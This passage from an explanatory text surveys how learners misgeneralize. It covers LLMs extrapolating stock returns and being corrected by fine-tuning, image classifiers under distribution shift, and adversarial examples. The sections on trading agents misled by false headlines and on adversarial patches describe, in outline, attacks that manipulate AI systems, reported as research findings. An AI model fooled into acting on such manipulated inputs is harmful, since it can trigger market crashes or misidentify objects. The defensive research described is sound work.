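The number $\rho$ is the *persistence* of the series. At 0, each value is independent of the last and the best forecast is always zero. At 1, the latest value is the best forecast of the next. Qwen saw at least 40 past values and forecast the next two, then saw one more value and forecast again, and so on. It thus forecast each value twice, first two steps ahead and then one step ahead. The change between the two forecasts is the *revision*. Gao and colleagues estimated the coefficient $b$ in

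$$\text{actual value} - \text{final forecast} = a + b \times \text{revision}.$$

For a good forecaster, $b$ is zero, because a revision doesn't predict the error that remains. If $b$ is −0.456, a forecaster who raises a forecast by 10 overreacts and is about 4.6 too high on average.

A useful benchmark always forecasts that the latest value will repeat, which gives a coefficient of $-(1-\rho)/2$. The table compares this rule with Qwen in its original state, after a warning against extrapolation, and after further training.

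| Persistence $\rho$ | Repeat the latest value | Original Qwen | Qwen with a warning | Qwen after further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | −0.500 | −0.456 | −0.438 | −0.073 |
| 0.2 | −0.400 | −0.448 | −0.344 | −0.059 |
| 0.4 | −0.300 | −0.365 | −0.286 | −0.068 |
| 0.6 | −0.200 | −0.362 | −0.224 | −0.045 |
| 0.8 | −0.100 | −0.315 | −0.155 | −0.003 |
| 1.0 | 0.000 | −0.260 | −0.150 | −0.027 |

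The original model overreacted to every series, most strongly to the least persistent ones. In 2023, Hassan Afrouzi and colleagues found the same trend in about 200 people. With a warning, Qwen's forecasts came close to those of the repeat rule, except on the most persistent series. Calling the model "a sophisticated rational investor" made almost no difference.

These coefficients don't prove that Qwen was following trends. Random variation in its forecasts would also make $b$ negative, because a random increase in a forecast raises both the revision and the overshoot. But the forecasts clearly varied too much. At zero persistence, where the ideal forecast never changes, Qwen's forecasts had a standard deviation of 18.9, nearly as large as the 20 of the series itself. Further training cut the forecasts' standard deviation to 4.0.

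That further training is called *fine-tuning*, and it continues a finished model's education with examples of the behaviour one wants. Gao and colleagues used about 30,000 examples, each pairing a series with its ideal forecast. To avoid damaging the model's other abilities, they used low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original numbers and trains a small addition. A layer of the network that turned an input $x$ into $W_0x$ now produces

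$$h = W_0x + BAx.$$

Training adjusts two thin tables of numbers, $A$ and $B$, and leaves the original table, $W_0$, fixed. If $W_0$ had 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, it would hold 25 million numbers. With $A$ at 8 rows by 5,000 columns and $B$ at 5,000 rows by 8 columns, $A$ and $B$ together would hold only 80,000. Because $B$ starts at zero, the model at first behaves exactly as it did before. All the training cost a few hundred dollars, and afterwards no coefficient differed reliably from zero.

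The ideal forecast for real stocks is unknown, so the researchers trained the model on actual returns instead. Each example gave a company's returns over 12 months, without names or dates, and its return in the next month. They trained the model on American stocks from 2001 to 2011, used data from 2012 to 2015 to decide when to stop training, and tested it on S&P 500 companies from 2016 to 2024.

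Before fine-tuning, the weight on last month's return was 0.394, so if one stock had returned 10 percentage points more than another, its forecast was about 4 points higher. A warning about extrapolation reduced the weight to 0.234, while the "rational investor" instruction raised it slightly. Fine-tuning changed the weight to −0.120, so a higher return last month now led to a lower forecast.

It may have learned this too strongly. The corresponding weight for actual returns in the test years was only −0.048, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.10 to zero. The fine-tuned model's average forecast was also too high, at 2.9% a month, while the original model's forecast of 1.1% matched the actual average return. Fine-tuning did make the forecasts better at distinguishing between stocks. A forecast one percentage point higher now went with a return 0.14 points higher,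 compared with 0.07 points lower before. But the forecasts explained only about 0.1% of the variation in returns.

Fine-tuning corrected the direction of the error, but the resulting model could predict very little, as one would expect in a competitive market. It also gave the model a new prior, learned from data from 2001 to 2011, which could go out of date like the old one.

### Whether newer models still extrapolate

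Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, offer some reason to think the habit might fade. They put 16 questions from the psychology of judgement to 12 models from 2023 and 2024, and repeated each question 100 times. Ten were about beliefs, such as whether a coin is due to land tails. The other six were about preferences, such as whether someone avoids a gamble over gains but accepts an equivalent one over losses.

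As models advanced, their beliefs became more rational, while their preferences became less rational and more like people's. Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro answered two of the ten belief questions correctly, and its successor, Gemini 1.5 Pro, answered all ten correctly. Anthropic's Claude 2 gave the typical human answer to one of the six preference questions, and the later Claude 3 Opus did so for four. Bini and colleagues conjecture that more data and computing power help a model find the statistically correct answer, while training on human feedback teaches it human preferences.

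They also ran a version of the test with series of known persistence. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro made nearly rational forecasts one step ahead, while three smaller models, including GPT-4o, overestimated the persistence. Chen and colleagues may therefore have tested a model that was especially prone to extrapolate. But the larger models also overestimated persistence when they forecast five steps ahead or were told the kind of formula that generated the series. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is newer than any model in this comparison, extrapolated from S&P 500 returns much as GPT-4o did, suggesting that a model can forecast an abstract series well and still misjudge the stock market.

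*Reflexivity as Prompt (2026)* tested how well newer models predict the direction of markets, and gave some of them an explanation of how rising prices can lead to further rises. The explanation generally helped Gemini 3 Pro, helped GPT-5 only when it had a longer price history, and made little difference to Claude 4.6. Like human traders, the models could know that a market had risen too far without knowing when it would turn.

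More recent models have traded in simulations, which test extrapolation only indirectly. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, on three periods of US market history. Each week, the models chose among 56 large stocks using prices, news and indicators of market risk. None of the 91 runs had a statistically significant return beyond what its exposure to the market and to broad investing styles would explain.

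In the 2020 crash, the models held an average of 69% of their money in stocks at the peak, 14% at the bottom and only 42% at the end of June, after most of the recovery. An investor who expected the fall to continue would behave this way, but so would one who simply reduced risk when the indicators turned bad. Across all three periods, the stocks the models sold beat the market by an average of 0.32% over the next five days, which fits a tendency to sell just before a reversal. But they mainly bought stock in companies with good news, so recent returns explain only part of their trading.

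### Where the habit comes from

Language models did not evolve by foraging. If people evolved to expect clumped resources, the models could have picked up that expectation only indirectly, from text that people wrote. The models' forecasts are therefore little evidence about whether people inherit the habit, but they do show that a learner can acquire such a habit without evolving it.

Gao and colleagues think that the models learned to extrapolate past returns by training on financial news, analysts' reports and investment forums, where writers often assume that trends will continue. People who rated the models' answers during later training may have reinforced this. The explanation is plausible, but GPT-4o differs from people in some ways. Forcerank participants reacted more to losses, while GPT-4o reacted more to recent gains. People expect higher returns after seeing a chart of prices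 than after seeing a chart of returns, and GPT-4o did the opposite. These differences don't rule out copying, since what people write about stocks need not match how they rank them. But GPT-4o treated "cash flows" similarly, which suggests that it learned something broader than how people write about stocks.

The learner may have misgeneralized a sensible rule for persistent quantities to returns. Prices, populations and sales figures usually stay near their last values, so a learner that has seen many such series has good reason to expect the next number to resemble the last. Returns are changes in price, and they have almost none of that persistence. After a share rises from $100 to $110, $110 is a good forecast of next week's price, but the 10% gain gives little reason to expect another.

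This explanation fits Qwen well at low persistence, where its coefficient was close to that of the repeat rule. It fits less well at a persistence of 1, where repeating the latest value is the best possible forecast and Qwen still overreacted. GPT-4o also failed to respond to a strong zigzag, which is hard to justify whatever rule it started with.

The explanations are compatible, because people could have learned or inherited a rule that suits persistent things and used it when writing about the world, and models could then have learned it from that writing. The success of fine-tuning is not evidence for one over the other, since training can change a habit whatever its origin. A better test would be to train otherwise identical models on texts that differ only in how often they describe trends as continuing, then compare their forecasts.

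### Momentum and the equal-split portfolio

Investors who follow trends are sometimes right. Narasimhan Jegadeesh and Sheridan Titman reported in 1993 that American stocks that had done well over the previous three to twelve months tended to keep doing better than those that had done badly. A strategy that bought the winners of the past six months, bet against the losers and held both positions for six months earned about 12% a year from 1965 to 1989. Economists call this pattern *momentum*, and one common explanation is that investors take time to absorb news. However, Werner De Bondt and Richard Thaler had found in 1985 that past losers tended to outperform past winners over three to five years.

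Extrapolation has tended to lose over a week or a month, win over several months and lose again over several years. The Forcerank results cover only the shortest of these periods, and Da and colleagues point out that weekly forecasts do not directly address the others. The expectation that "trends continue" does not specify a period, so whether it pays depends on how far back the investor looks and how long they then hold the stock.

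Wang's simulations also included a simple trend-following rule based on moving averages of prices. It gained 19.0% in 2026 and 67.4% in 2020, more than the average for any of the six models, while the S&P 500 gained 12.1% and 17.2%. In 2022 the rule lost 5.9% while the index lost 18.6%, but five of the six models did better than the rule on average. Hindsight inflates the rule's 2020 gain, because the 56 stocks are companies that were still large years later. An equal investment in all of them would have returned 40.1% that year. The models chose from the same list but didn't match the return of either the rule or the equal investment.

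Momentum isn't reliable either. It did very badly in the spring of 2009, when the stocks that had fallen furthest in the financial crisis rebounded. Using S&P 500 data from 2016 to 2024, Gao and colleagues report slightly negative weights on returns from earlier in the past year, none of them statistically significant.

Another simple rule ignores past returns and puts an equal share of the money, $1/N$, in each of $N$ assets. In portfolio theory, investors instead choose the shares that give the best trade-off between expected return and risk, which requires estimating every asset's average return and how all the assets move together. For 25 assets, that means estimating 25 averages, 25 variances and 300 covariances from a limited history. In 2009, Victor DeMiguel, Lorenzo Garlappi and Raman Uppal compared 14 such methods with the equal split on seven datasets and found that none was consistently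 better. They calculated that the standard method would need about 3,000 months of data, or 250 years, to outperform the equal split with 25 assets.

The bias-variance argument also applies to dividing money among assets. An equal split assumes that all the assets are equally promising, which is almost certainly false, but it adds no estimation error. Competition probably makes the assumption less harmful, because traders bid up assets that look obviously better until they are no longer such bargains. Restoring the equal shares also means selling some recent winners and buying recent losers, which helps when returns reverse. Simple expectations can therefore do well in a competitive market if they don't depend on a pattern that other traders have already eliminated by trading on it.

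### Trading on false information

The errors so far came from genuine returns, but trading programs that read news are also vulnerable to people who falsify the information. In *TradeTrap*, Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025) tested trading agents, in which a language model makes the decisions, on one month of American stock prices. An agent that chose its own steps earned 11.59% with genuine news, 7.81% without news and 5.26% with false news. An agent that followed a fixed sequence of steps earned 5.83% with the false news, and its largest fall from a previous high was 0.99%, compared with 4.92% for the first agent.

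Yan and colleagues attribute the second agent's steadiness to its design rather than to an ability to recognize falsehoods. It kept only about a quarter of its money invested, so its mistakes cost less. The test covered one month and left out trading fees, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere.

Many agents reading the same false report could do more harm than one. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, explain why adding more agents need not help. Suppose that $N$ traders each make errors with variance $\sigma^2$, and that the errors of any two traders have a correlation of $c$. The variance of their average error is

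$$\frac{(1-c)\sigma^2}{N} + c\sigma^2.$$

Independent errors cancel out as more traders join, but shared errors remain. Ross and colleagues measured how seven models traded in 64 situations, excluding trading that a gap between price and value would justify. Averaging the remaining trading over any number of models would still leave about half of a single model's variance. Models that scored higher on general tests behaved more alike.

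In a simulated market, agreement among language models kept prices closer to true values when their information was accurate and they replaced traders who bought and sold at random. When every model received the same misleading commentary, they all traded on the same mistake, and the average pricing error rose to between five and seven times its baseline level. Adding more models made the error larger.

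*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) found that three recent models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, sold an entire holding after one false headline. In the paper's simulated market, 400 agents that behaved this way caused a crash in every run. People make this mistake too. In 2000, a false press release about the technology company Emulex wiped out $2.2 billion of its market value in 16 minutes.

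A crash can also deepen without any false information. Wang and Saxena simulated a fall as large as the brief American market crash of 2010. Adding 400 agents that sold as prices fell increased it from 9.2% to 17.3%. The trading pause that American exchanges use for large stocks never started in the simulations with the false headline. Automatic halts and strict loss limits removed both effects when they ran outside the language model, where its forecasts could not override them.

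## Image classifiers: new photographs and designed perturbations

Image recognition lets researchers study a learner's failures without competition changing the patterns it learned. A pattern in stock prices fades as traders act on it, but cats don't look different because programs have learned to recognize them. Researchers can test a program on new photographs that nobody chose to mislead it, and then on photographs that an attacker has altered to mislead it.

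An image classifier assigns a picture to one category from a fixed list. Most are neural networks that learn from labelled examples, and researchers evaluate them on a test set of pictures kept out of training. The two main collections in this research are CIFAR-10, which has 32-by-32-pixel pictures in ten categories, such as cats and trucks, and ImageNet, which has larger photographs in 1,000 categories.

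### New photographs from the same source

By 2019, researchers had been tuning classifiers on the ImageNet and CIFAR-10 test sets for almost a decade. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new version of each to test whether classifiers would score as well on new pictures. For ImageNet, they took photographs from the same website as the original set, uploaded in a similar period, and gave workers the same labelling instructions. Every network was less accurate on the new pictures, by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet network's accuracy fell from 83% to 72%.

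One possible cause was that researchers had gradually fitted their networks to quirks of the old test pictures. The newest networks should then have lost the most. Instead, the ranking barely changed and the better networks lost slightly less. The ImageNet results lay close to a straight line:

$$\text{new accuracy} = 1.11 \times \text{old accuracy} - 20.2.$$

A network that scored 70% on the old pictures would score about 57.5% on the new ones, and one that scored 80% would score about 68.6%.

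The new pictures seem to have been a little harder. To check the labels, several workers looked at each photograph and selected it if it showed the right category. Recht and colleagues built three correctly labeled test sets that differed in how often workers had selected the photographs. On the set with an average selection rate of 93%, networks scored 2 percentage points higher than on the original set. They scored 3 points lower at 85% and 12 points lower at 73%, the rate closest to the original's.

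A model with a single scale of difficulty can produce such a line. Suppose that a network has skill $s$ and that the difficulty of the pictures follows a bell curve with average $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. If the chance of a correct answer rises with $s$ minus the difficulty, also along a bell curve, then

$$\text{accuracy} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. If harder pictures lower the value in brackets by one third for every network, old scores of 83%, 56.5% and 35% become 73%, 43% and 24%. The three real networks with those old scores got 72%, 44% and 24%. Recht and colleagues offer the model as an illustration and not as the true explanation.

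Much of the drop later turned out to come from how the pictures were matched. Only about ten workers judged each photograph, so the selection rates were rough. If most candidate photographs are unclear, one that eight of ten workers selected is more likely to be a mediocre picture whose rate came out high by chance than an excellent one whose rate came out low. Matching on these rough rates therefore makes the new set harder than the rates suggest. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues remeasured the rates and corrected for this kind of bias, which left only about 3.6 points of the original 11.7-point drop unexplained.

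### When better scores stop carrying over

Researchers found similar lines on other datasets and named the pattern *accuracy on the line*. If the pattern held everywhere, designers could improve accuracy on ordinary test data and expect accuracy on shifted data to rise too.

A classifier that is more accurate than another on photographs like its training set can be less accurate on new ones. Suppose classifiers are trained to distinguish waterbirds from land birds, and 95% of the training photographs show the birds in front of their usual background. A classifier that uses only the background scores 95% on these photographs, while one that uses only the bird's shape might score 90%. If only 5% of the new photographs show the usual background and the rest have the backgrounds swapped, the first classifier scores 5% and the second still scores 90%.

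Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found milder reversals in real data. They mainly studied tumour detection in tissue images, and tested the networks on images from a hospital that was absent from training. They retrained only the last layer of each of ten networks, for one to ten passes through the data. For nearly all the networks, more passes slightly raised accuracy on the familiar hospitals and lowered it on the new one. The trend disappeared when they plotted all ten networks together using only their ten-pass versions, which may be why earlier surveys missed it. They also found reversals, to differing extents, in four of five other datasets.

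Other studies found conditions under which the line fails. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) reports a moon-shaped relationship when a misleading feature goes with the right answer in training. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) made the line slope downwards by combining a misleading feature with many wrong training labels. This happened only when the network fit the wrong labels exactly, and stopping the training earlier restored the usual line.

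By 2025, researchers were asking whether the line came partly from how they built their tests. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for groups of new images where the line broke down. According to MIT's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, they trained thousands of models and picked out images misclassified by the models that did best on the old data. Any such search will find some failures, but these images shared recognizable content, and the researchers separated out those that were simply hard to classify. Averaging over the whole test set had hidden these groups. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* goes further and argues that tests showing the line don't contain the harmful shifts they are supposed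 to measure.

Newer networks do better on the older tests. *LAION-C* (2025) introduced harsher distortions because modern networks' scores had levelled off on the standard set of corrupted pictures. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that newer networks' confidence matched their accuracy more closely on the rebuilt ImageNet set than on the original, while older networks' confidence was less reliable on the rebuilt set. *CNS-Bench* (2025) attributed the advantage of larger networks in one family on altered images to their higher accuracy on unaltered ones, as the line would predict.

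*OODBench* (2026), which tested large models that handle both images and text, fits less well with the idea of a single scale of difficulty. The models' losses on different samples of hard images had correlations above 0.9 with each other, but a correlation of −0.65 with their losses on unfamiliar kinds of image. This suggests that unfamiliar images were not just harder versions of familiar ones.

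### Backgrounds, textures and simple features

A network that relies on backgrounds has usually learned something true about its training photographs. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) give the example of a network that learns to recognize insects from pictures taken among leaves and then fails when an insect appears somewhere else. Researchers call this *shortcut learning* and link it to *simplicity bias*, the tendency of neural networks to learn simple patterns rather than complicated ones that fit the same data. This tendency probably helps networks learn many kinds of real data, as Goldblum and colleagues argued, but it can also lead a network to rely on the background when the background is simpler to detect than the insect.

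Simplicity doesn't fully explain why a network would use the background when the object alone is enough to classify the image. In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) studied this in classifiers that add up weighted features. They found two causes, one in the geometry of the training data and the other in its statistics.

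A small calculation shows the statistical cause. Suppose a classifier uses two features, the bird's shape and the background, each coded +1 if it indicates a waterbird and −1 if it indicates a land bird. Shape is always right, and background is right 90% of the time. Both weights start at zero, and the first adjustment to each is proportional to how often the feature is right minus how often it is wrong. This is 1 for shape and 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 for background, so the background initially gets 80% as much weight as the shape. Later adjustments shrink as the errors shrink, so the unnecessary background weight can take a very long time to fade.

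The classifier still gets every training picture right, because the shape counts for 1 and a misleading background for only 0.8. But accuracy on the training pictures doesn't show how the classifier handles a partly hidden bird. If reeds hide half of the bird, its shape counts for only 0.5, and a misleading background makes the classifier get the picture wrong.

The geometric cause is that the usual training procedure favours small weights. A classifier can sort the many typical pictures mainly by background and use shape to correct the few exceptions, which can take smaller weights than separating all the pictures by shape.

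Texture may be another shortcut. In 2019, Robert Geirhos and colleagues reported that standard networks relied more on texture than on shape, whereas people rely mainly on shape. Their tests included pictures with conflicting cues, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin. *Promoting Shape Bias in CNNs* (2025) recounts that Geirhos's team then trained networks on pictures with randomized textures. Those networks relied more on shape and performed better on corrupted images.

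The texture finding is now disputed. A picture with conflicting cues shows which cue a network favors, but not how well it could classify using either one alone. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) instead suppresses one kind of feature at a time, and rejects the original conclusion. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) re-examines the cue-conflict test. The evidence that networks rely on backgrounds doesn't depend on this dispute.

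### Adversarial examples

More than a decade ago, Christian Szegedy and colleagues discovered that changes too small for people to notice could make a network misclassify a picture. An altered picture of this kind is an *adversarial example*. Formally, let $x$ be a picture whose correct category is $c^*$, and let $p(c \mid x)$ be the probability that the network gives to category $c$. The attacker looks for a change $\delta$ such that

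$$\arg\max_c\, p(c \mid x+\delta) \neq c^* \quad\text{and}\quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon.$$

The first condition requires the network's top answer to be wrong. The second limits how much any single colour value in the picture can change. On CIFAR-10 the usual limit is 8/255, so no value may change by more than 8 on the scale of 0 to 255.

*Robust accuracy* is the share of test pictures that a network still classifies correctly when an attacker may make any change within the limit. Nobody can try every change, so researchers estimate it by running a set of strong attacks and counting the pictures the network still gets right. This estimate can overstate the true figure. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) examined a typical CIFAR-10 network that classified 94.78% of ordinary test pictures correctly but had a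 robust accuracy of 0%.

Random changes of the same size do far less damage. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues gave an early explanation in 2015, which starts from a classifier that simply multiplies each of a picture's $D$ values by a weight $w_i$ and adds the results. An attacker who moves every value by $\epsilon$ in the harmful direction changes the total by

$$\epsilon \sum_{i=1}^{D} |w_i|.$$

The attacker coordinates many tiny changes so that their effects add up. If the weights are all about the same size, random moves of $\epsilon$ up or down mostly cancel out, and their typical effect is smaller than that of the designed change by a factor of $\sqrt{D}$. A CIFAR-10 picture has $D = 3{,}072$ values (32 × 32 pixels in three colours), so the designed change has about 55 times the effect of a typical random one.

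Real networks are not this simple. Salvatore and colleagues point out that attacks work better when they take many small steps and recalculate the harmful direction each time. If networks were nearly linear within the limit, a single step would work as well.

### Learning categories from invisible changes

Perhaps the attacker's changes contain real information about the categories. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a *feature* as any function $f$ that turns a picture into a number. With two categories, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

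$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] > 0.$$

It is robustly useful if it still does so, on average, after the attacker has made the worst allowed change to each picture:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\; y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0.$$

Ordinary training rewards a network only for predicting the label correctly, so it will learn faint patterns that people can't see if they help it do so. An attacker can then reverse those patterns.

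To test this, Ilyas and colleagues gave each CIFAR-10 training picture a new target category at random. They altered the picture slightly until a standard network put it in the target category, then changed its label to match. Most of the labels would now look wrong to a person, since a picture that still looked like a dog might be labeled "cat". But a new network trained only on these pictures classified 63.3% of the unaltered test pictures correctly. Guessing would give 10%, and normal training gave 95.3%.

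A second version used a fixed rule for the new labels, so that every dog might be labelled a cat and every cat a truck. The visible features were now systematically misleading, since a network that learned to call anything dog-shaped a cat would get ordinary dogs wrong. The new network still got 43.7% of the test pictures right, so it must have learned the invisible changes, and these must carry information about real cats and dogs. Ilyas and colleagues suggest that an attack on one network often works on another because both have learned similar faint patterns.

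The result doesn't cover all adversarial examples. Ilyas and colleagues cite work by Preetum Nakkiran, who built adversarial examples that don't exploit such features. A new network can't learn the categories from these examples.

The faint features may also be useful for only one kind of training. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested them with methods that learn without labels, such as filling in the hidden parts of an image. The faint features were of little use to these methods, while features that people can see carried over well. Li and colleagues therefore call the faint features shortcuts tied to a way of learning. They also found that networks trained without labels on robust features remained easy to attack, so removing the faint features from the data may not be enough to prevent attacks.

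Fine detail might also mislead a network when there is no attacker. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Jammers*, used 50,000 unaltered ImageNet photographs to compare a standard network with one trained to resist attacks. The standard network correctly classified 10.0% of the photographs that the resistant one got wrong, and the resistant network correctly classified 4.3% that the standard one got wrong. When they filtered the fine detail out of this second group, the standard network got up to 31.8% of it right.

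They conclude that fine detail had worked against the visible content. That may be true, but they chose these photographs because the standard network failed on them, so almost any change could only help. Trimming 2% from the edges removed about a third of the photographs from the group, and roughly as many others replaced them, which is also what would happen with borderline cases.

### How many images a network accepts as a cat

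Salvatore and colleagues looked for an explanation in images outside a network's training data. They considered all possible images that a network assigns to one category, such as "cat", with at least 90% confidence. They sampled this set by starting with random coloured noise and adjusting the pixels until the confidence passed 90%, and the resulting images still looked like noise.

They then measured how many dimensions the samples covered. If $\lambda_j$ is the variance of the samples in direction $j$, the *participation ratio* is

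$$\frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}.$$

Equal variances in three directions give a ratio of 3, while variances of 8, 1 and 1 give about 1.5, because most of the variance is in one direction. The ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for the standard CIFAR-10 network, and about 10 for real photographs of one category. A second method, based on the distances between neighbouring samples, gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for the photographs.

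A set that extends in nearly every direction tends to be close to every image. Two random numbers between 0 and 1 have an average squared difference of 1/6. In a simple model where the set is an ellipsoid with $d$ dimensions at a random position in a space of $D$, each direction in which it doesn't extend therefore adds 1/6 to its squared distance from a random image:

$$\text{expected squared distance} \approx \frac{D-d}{6} + \text{any remaining distance along the other } d \text{ directions}.$$

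The first term is about 509 with 20 dimensions out of 3,072, and 2 with 3,060. In the paper's simulations, the total fell from about 500 to about 50 as the ellipsoid grew to full dimension. On this account, adversarial examples exist because every image of a dog is close to one that the network would classify as a cat.

This implies that networks with higher robust accuracy should have lower-dimensional sets, and that those sets should be farther from a random image. Both predictions held across 18 networks. In the most robust ones, the participation ratio was down to about 250, still far above 10. A few samples from their lowest-dimensional categories looked like a horse, a dog or a deer.

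The pattern also holds for larger pictures. A standard ImageNet network covered over 130,000 of 150,528 dimensions. CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a text, covered over 135,000. Real photographs usually score about 0.3 against a simple description, but the researchers easily produced noise that scored 0.6. The set of images matching a string of meaningless letters was as large as the set matching "a photo of a bedroom".

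This evidence strongly supports the claim that training on photographs leaves a network's answers to other images unconstrained, since nothing in training penalized a network for calling noise a cat. The evidence about what causes adversarial examples is weaker. The participation ratio measures how widely samples spread, not how much space the set fills. For example, the 3,072 pictures that are black except for one value at full brightness have a ratio of 3,071 but fill no space. The samples also began as random noise, which already varies in every direction. Finally, the 18 networks show only a correlation, because nobody had trained them to have low-dimensional sets. Resistance to attack might reduce the dimension instead of the other way round.

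The comparison with people is also indirect. It uses photographs of cats, although people would accept drawings and slightly noisy photographs too.

Some researchers instead attribute the errors to the high dimension of image space, where almost every picture can be close to one that the network misclassifies, even if errors are rare. Others think that networks fail only when an attack moves a picture away from anything a camera would produce, but David Stutz and colleagues found adversarial examples among natural-looking variations too. Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues proved that, in a simple model, learning to resist attacks takes many more training examples than learning to classify. Salvatore and colleagues acknowledge that the field has reached no consensus.

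Their account and that of Ilyas and colleagues describe different failures of a prior. In the relabelling experiment, the network's expectations about natural images were correct, and the attacker exploited them. If attacks only exposed arbitrary behaviour on inputs that training never covered, a second network trained on the altered pictures could hardly have learned to recognize real dogs. Nakkiran's examples, however, fit arbitrary behaviour better. Both causes could easily operate in the same network.

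### The price of protection

The main defence is *adversarial training*. At each step, the designer attacks the current network and trains it on the altered pictures with their correct labels. In place of the usual average loss, the network minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \text{loss}(x+\delta,\, y)\Big].$$

Ilyas and colleagues describe this as imposing a prior, because it discourages the network from relying on features that an attacker could reverse, even useful ones. A network that gives up useful features should lose some accuracy on ordinary pictures.

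Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, measured this loss for 186 protected networks published from 2018 to 2024. Papers on such networks usually report the networks' accuracy with and without attacks, but not what an unprotected network would have scored. The table gives averages, and its last column covers only the 90 networks for which Bunzel found an unprotected network of exactly the same design. CIFAR-100 has 100 categories. "Total change" is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

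| Test and attacker's limit | Networks | Accuracy on ordinary pictures | Accuracy under attack | Gap to the best ordinary network | Gap to the same design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per value | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | −12.0 points | −7.9 points |
| CIFAR-10, total change of 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | −7.7 points | −4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per value | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | −29.5 points | −14.0 points |
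| ImageNet, 4/255 per value | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | −17.9 points | −8.5 points |

Comparing networks of the same design is fairer, though differences in training data may still affect the result. The gap has narrowed, but the ten most robust ImageNet networks were still an average of 13.1 points behind the best ordinary one.

Whether this is worth paying depends on how often attacks occur. The ImageNet figures imply that a matching unprotected network gets about 81.6% of ordinary pictures right, and suppose that it gets none right under attack. If $a$ is the share of pictures that an attacker has altered, the two kinds of network do equally well when

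$$(1-a) \times 8.5 = a \times 46.7,$$

which gives an $a$ of about 15%. Below that, the unprotected network makes fewer mistakes overall. An operator would still choose protection if mistakes under attack cost much more than others, as they might in a car.

Protection against attacks doesn't necessarily help with natural shifts. Recht and colleagues tested one adversarially trained network on their new CIFAR-10 pictures, and its accuracy was almost exactly what the other networks' results would predict from its accuracy on the original test set. One network is little evidence, but the result suggests that the two problems need separate remedies.

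An attacker may also ignore the limit the designer assumed. A printed patch can change part of a scene as much as the attacker likes, and *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (2026) found that such patches still fool recent models that locate objects in pictures. One small model, InternVL3-2B, failed in 57.7% of cases on familiar kinds of scene, almost always by missing the object. On driving scenes, which the patches were not designed for, it failed in only 35.4% of cases. But failures in which it reported the wrong object, or an object in the wrong place, rose from about 1% of cases to 31%. A car's other systems may detect a missing object, but they can't easily detect a misidentified or misplaced one. Adversarial training has a similar weakness in Go, where programs trained against known attacks still lost to new ones.

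### Robust networks and human categories

In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested whether networks that ignore changes people can't see also sort pictures more as people do. They took four of the most robust ImageNet networks, two at a time, and searched for images that one network would confidently classify as, say, a lion and the other as a race car. An image generator trained on photographs produced the candidates, so the results contained object-like forms instead of noise. Sixty people then chose between the two categories for 1,008 such images, with ten people judging each.

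The networks each agreed with people 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, while the other participants' majority view predicted a person's choice about 86% of the time. Even on the images where all ten people agreed, the networks did no better than chance.

The two networks disagree about every image and people can side with only one of them, so agreement across the four networks must average 50% whatever people choose. The lack of a standout network is the informative result, because when Reznik and colleagues simulated people whose choices followed one of the networks, that network scored between 85.5% and 87.9%.

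Their test of 17 other robust networks avoids this problem, since none had been used to create the images. These networks' answers matched an individual person's 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. The more robust of the 17 did not reliably match people more often. The above-chance scores are consistent with other studies' finding that adversarial training makes networks resemble human vision in some ways, but the gap between networks and people is still substantial.

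The search looked for disagreements, so the results don't show how often a robust network would differ from people on ordinary photographs. People may have similar weaknesses that nobody can find, because researchers can't run thousands of rounds of optimization against one person's visual system.

Adversarial training keeps a network's answer stable within a small distance of each training picture. It doesn't directly teach the network where to put the boundary between lions and race cars farther from those pictures, which is where the generated images came from. Reznik and colleagues suggest trying generative classifiers, which learn what pictures of each category look like as well as how to tell the categories apart. These have predicted people's choices better than ordinary classifiers on CIFAR-10 and handwritten digits, but researchers have yet to test whether their boundaries are more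 human-like on ImageNet.

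## Go programs beaten by weak players' tactics

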